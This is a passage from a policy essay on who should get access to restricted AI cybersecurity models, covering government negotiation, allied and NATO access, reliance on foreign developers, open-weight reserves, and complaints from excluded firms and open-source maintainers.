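One proposal would have the Office of the National Cyber Director and the National Security Council convene a task force to decide which networks most need help. Officials would then negotiate access agreements with developers on behalf of agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. The agreements would cover current and future models, including cheaper ones as well as the best.

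This would help a water utility, which has little bargaining power. Agreements that cover future models would also spare everyone from rushing to arrange access again at each launch. The weakness is that the cyber director's office would carry it out. Most of the complaining officials blamed that office for the slow adoption of Mythos, and an agreement would not have given agencies the guidance they were waiting for.

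It is also unclear how much the government can demand. In May, Ball and Frazier (2026) argued in *Kicking the Tires* that the administration had no authority to make developers submit models for vetting, and suggested a voluntary route through CAISI and CISA. The June executive order was voluntary, but ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to get a model withdrawn. Developers who saw this may not feel free to refuse a request.

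OpenAI's October blueprint is part of a broader plan. The company wants harmonised rules on transparency and accountability for leading developers, stronger public institutions to test models before deployment, and support for independent assessments. If a public institution tested a model, the developer would no longer be the only judge of how dangerous it is or how tightly to restrict it. But a testing laboratory has no special skill in choosing who gets access, such as which of two hospitals that both want the model should have it.

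The Comcast paper for Aspen Digital comes closer to a procedure for choosing members. It calls for public answers to five questions: who is eligible, what members must do in return, in what order they get access, who coordinates the process, and what happens to members who break the rules. It suggests existing American bodies as conveners, including the standards institute NIST and the councils through which each infrastructure sector works with the government.

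Coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the custom of telling the vendor about a flaw first, has been proposed as a model for access programmes. Researchers once risked threats for reporting flaws, and vendors sometimes denied that the flaws existed. Common rules made both sides more predictable without requiring a licence to look for bugs. The comparison is helpful but too favourable to access programmes. Anyone may report a flaw, whereas an access programme is meant to exclude some people, so it will produce more disputes. The disclosure rules also took more than two decades to develop from the first coordination centre in the late 1980s to an international standard. Access rules would need to develop faster, because open-weight models trail the best closed ones by months.

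In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take more control of these models regardless of what anyone proposes. He accepts that the security risks are real but wants some of the power shared, because he fears leaving the models with intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. An independent board with seats for developers, governments and defenders could share out that power. The board would publish the criteria and hear appeals, while the developers would still handle the daily vetting and could suspend an account in an emergency.

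A multinational board for choosing members would have a partial precedent in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, which connects national and company response teams around the world. Existing members sponsor new ones, so a team in a small country can get a recommendation from people who have worked with it. A developer could accept such recommendations as part of its vetting. But a multinational board could not overrule an American export order, so foreign members could rely little on its promises unless the US government agreed to respect them.

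### How allies get access

Britain gets some of its access through its AI Security Institute (AISI). Developers benefit from AISI's credible outside tests, so Britain has something to offer in return. But AISI's access doesn't allow British hospitals to use the models.

*OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reported in November that NATO works with OpenAI through its Communications and Information Agency. According to OpenAI, the agency gives NATO's core institutions access to cyber models, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens a month. That is heavy use, but tokens measure how much text the models read and wrote, so they are a poor measure of how many flaws anyone fixed. A member country's army would need its own arrangement, because this one covers only NATO's core institutions.

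OpenAI has also given cyber models to ENISA, to the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and to national cyber agencies in Germany and Poland. Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation uses Daybreak to find and fix flaws in civilian infrastructure. In June, Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reported further partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea.

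Government applicants went through the same vetting as commercial customers when OpenAI began briefing federal agencies and the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), according to a source in Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026). An identity check can confirm that an applicant is a real ministry, but it can't show whether the ministry will report a flaw or pass it to a spy agency. This concern mostly doesn't apply to companies. It matters especially for Ukraine, which is at war with Russia and has obvious uses for a flaw in Russian software.

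Providing access through public agencies has a large practical advantage. ENISA can search software that many EU institutions use, and ANSSI can judge which French utilities most need help. A national agency could also vet local applicants on a developer's behalf, since it knows the language and the companies. But a government might use this role to reward friendly firms or keep out researchers who embarrass it, so refused applicants should still be able to apply to the developer directly.

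Countries without close ties to Washington or a well-known testing institute have less to bargain with. Costa Rica, which declared a national emergency in 2022 after ransomware attacks on its government, needed help as much as any ally did, but it has far less to offer a developer than Britain does.

### What dependence on a foreign developer costs

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, their August paper on export controls, Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to the best models is becoming part of a country's cyber defence and that a foreign government can take it away. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power used to develop and run the leading models. A country that relies on either can therefore lose access to a model through a decision it had no part in, while attackers keep using stolen accounts or open-weight models.

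A producing country can also restore access selectively, and might ask for something in return, such as limits on cooperation with China. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this to satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny GPS in a crisis, and Europe, though an ally for decades, built its own system, Galileo, at great expense.

They don't think most countries can do the same with AI. They cite estimates that the cost of training a leading model has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that a single training run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Running another developer's open-weight model on domestic computers for government and critical infrastructure costs much less, at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Britain has taken roughly this route. It has strong researchers and its own supercomputers, but no leading developer of its own, since Google's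 parent company owns DeepMind.

The June suspension supports the central claim. Customers who used Fable 5 and Mythos 5 through large cloud companies lost access at the same time as everyone else. No contract with Anthropic could have preserved their access, because the company was obeying an order. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

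Evidence of actual damage is harder to find. Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few organisations could have come to rely on it, and they could still use older models. American users also lost both models, so being in the developer's home country did not protect them at first, but American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. A longer suspension, or one that began during a serious attack, could have harmed foreign defenders much more.

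Woodward and Rogoyski advise organisations to use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and to keep an open-weight model in reserve. In June, while Anthropic was under its directive from the US government, OpenAI was limiting GPT-5.6 to partners the same government had approved, so two American suppliers aren't enough. A Chinese service would be independent of the US government, but few European ministries would want to send it details of unfixed flaws in their systems.

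That makes the open-weight reserve the most useful part of the advice. They recommend storing the weights locally, since a government might restrict downloads, and regularly testing the switch to the reserve. The reserve isn't cheap to run, as Moonshot suggests using 64 or more specialised processors for Kimi K3. But sorting logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches are urgent don't require the best model, so a country could lose access to it for a month and still do most of its defensive work.

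Even with reserves, allies still need diplomacy. Woodward and Rogoyski want them to negotiate for published criteria, advance consultation, exemptions for allied defenders, and remedies if access stops. The American government has its own reason to agree. Campus Technology reports a warning that unpredictable restrictions on American models could push businesses and governments towards Chinese ones that appear easier to get. For a poorer country, though, better basic security should come first, as the two researchers acknowledge.

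### Objections from those left out

Companies outside a programme object that members get a commercial advantage. If two security firms bid for a hospital's business and only one has Mythos, that firm can find more flaws during the trial and will probably win, even if its staff are no better. The Comcast paper adds that when the selection criteria are secret, an excluded firm cannot tell whether it was too risky, irrelevant, or not well connected.

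Developers can reply that a small group is safer and that outsiders can increasingly buy products built on the models. These points address a hospital's complaint better than a rival security firm's, because the rival still needs a developer's approval to build such a product. A fairer rule would admit direct competitors at the same time if they meet the same published standard. That would add some risk of a leak, but much less than opening the programme to everyone.

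Independent researchers have a different complaint, about how companies choose outside testers. OpenAI runs its own network of testers and selects them through an application process, according to CyberScoop. A company has good reason to check who is attacking its models, but a researcher who wants to be invited back has a reason to go easy on the company. An independent board could reduce this pressure by filling some of the places.

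Defenders who qualify may still find the process too slow. Ondrejka, whose company sells planning software to military commands and so has an interest in looser access, complains that "the rules bind one side", because American defenders wait for authorisation, procurement and audits while attackers use whatever works. He is right about the delay, but he accepts that the danger is real. If defenders completed the approval process before an incident, they would avoid much of the delay and the checks would stay in place.

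Some practitioners think the advantage is smaller than all this implies. *An Open Letter on Transparent AI Cyber Protections* says that Mythos-class models are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", and that many of its signatories use other models for such work every day. If so, the excluded firms lose less than they fear. Excluding them would also protect the public less than Anthropic hopes, so the smaller advantage is a weak reason to keep them out.

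Open-source maintainers may have the strongest claim. Members search their code, often without asking, and the maintainers then have to deal with the reports for free. Donations help, as does Patch the Planet, a project partly funded by OpenAI that helps maintainers deal with flaws found using AI tools, according to Axios. But a company can end this charity. A better term of membership would require anyone who searches open-source code with a restricted model to send a tested repair with each serious report. Maintainers would still have to review the repair, but that is usually quicker than writing one.

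### Flaws in rival countries' software

Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from its models, which makes sense if the aim is to keep the models from the Chinese state. But Chinese companies sell routers, phones and cameras around the world. A criminal who finds a flaw in a Brazilian family's unpatched Chinese router can attack the family, or use the router to hide an attack on a hospital in Ohio. In the earlier comparison of disclosures, Chinese firms published far fewer additional flaws than Glasswing members after April, so their customers may be falling behind.

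One reply is that Chinese companies have capable models of their own, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, so their customers face only a delay of some months. Another is that secure Chinese products would make it harder for Western intelligence agencies to watch the Chinese state. That may be true, but flaws in those products also expose millions of people whom no agency has any reason to watch.

A Glasswing member or a public agency could help a Chinese company's customers without giving the company the model, by searching its product and sending it only the flaw and a suggested repair. The serious risk is that Chinese intelligence might learn of the flaw weeks before foreign users install the fix, because the company would have to report it to a Chinese ministry. That risk is probably worth taking for a phone that updates itself overnight. But if the flaw is in an old router that its owner will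 never update, telling the company could leave the owner worse off, and the money for the search would be better spent on replacing the router.

Much of the software in these products is open source, and Glasswing members already search that code for flaws. Repairs to shared components are public, so the Chinese manufacturer can include them in its next update without becoming a member.
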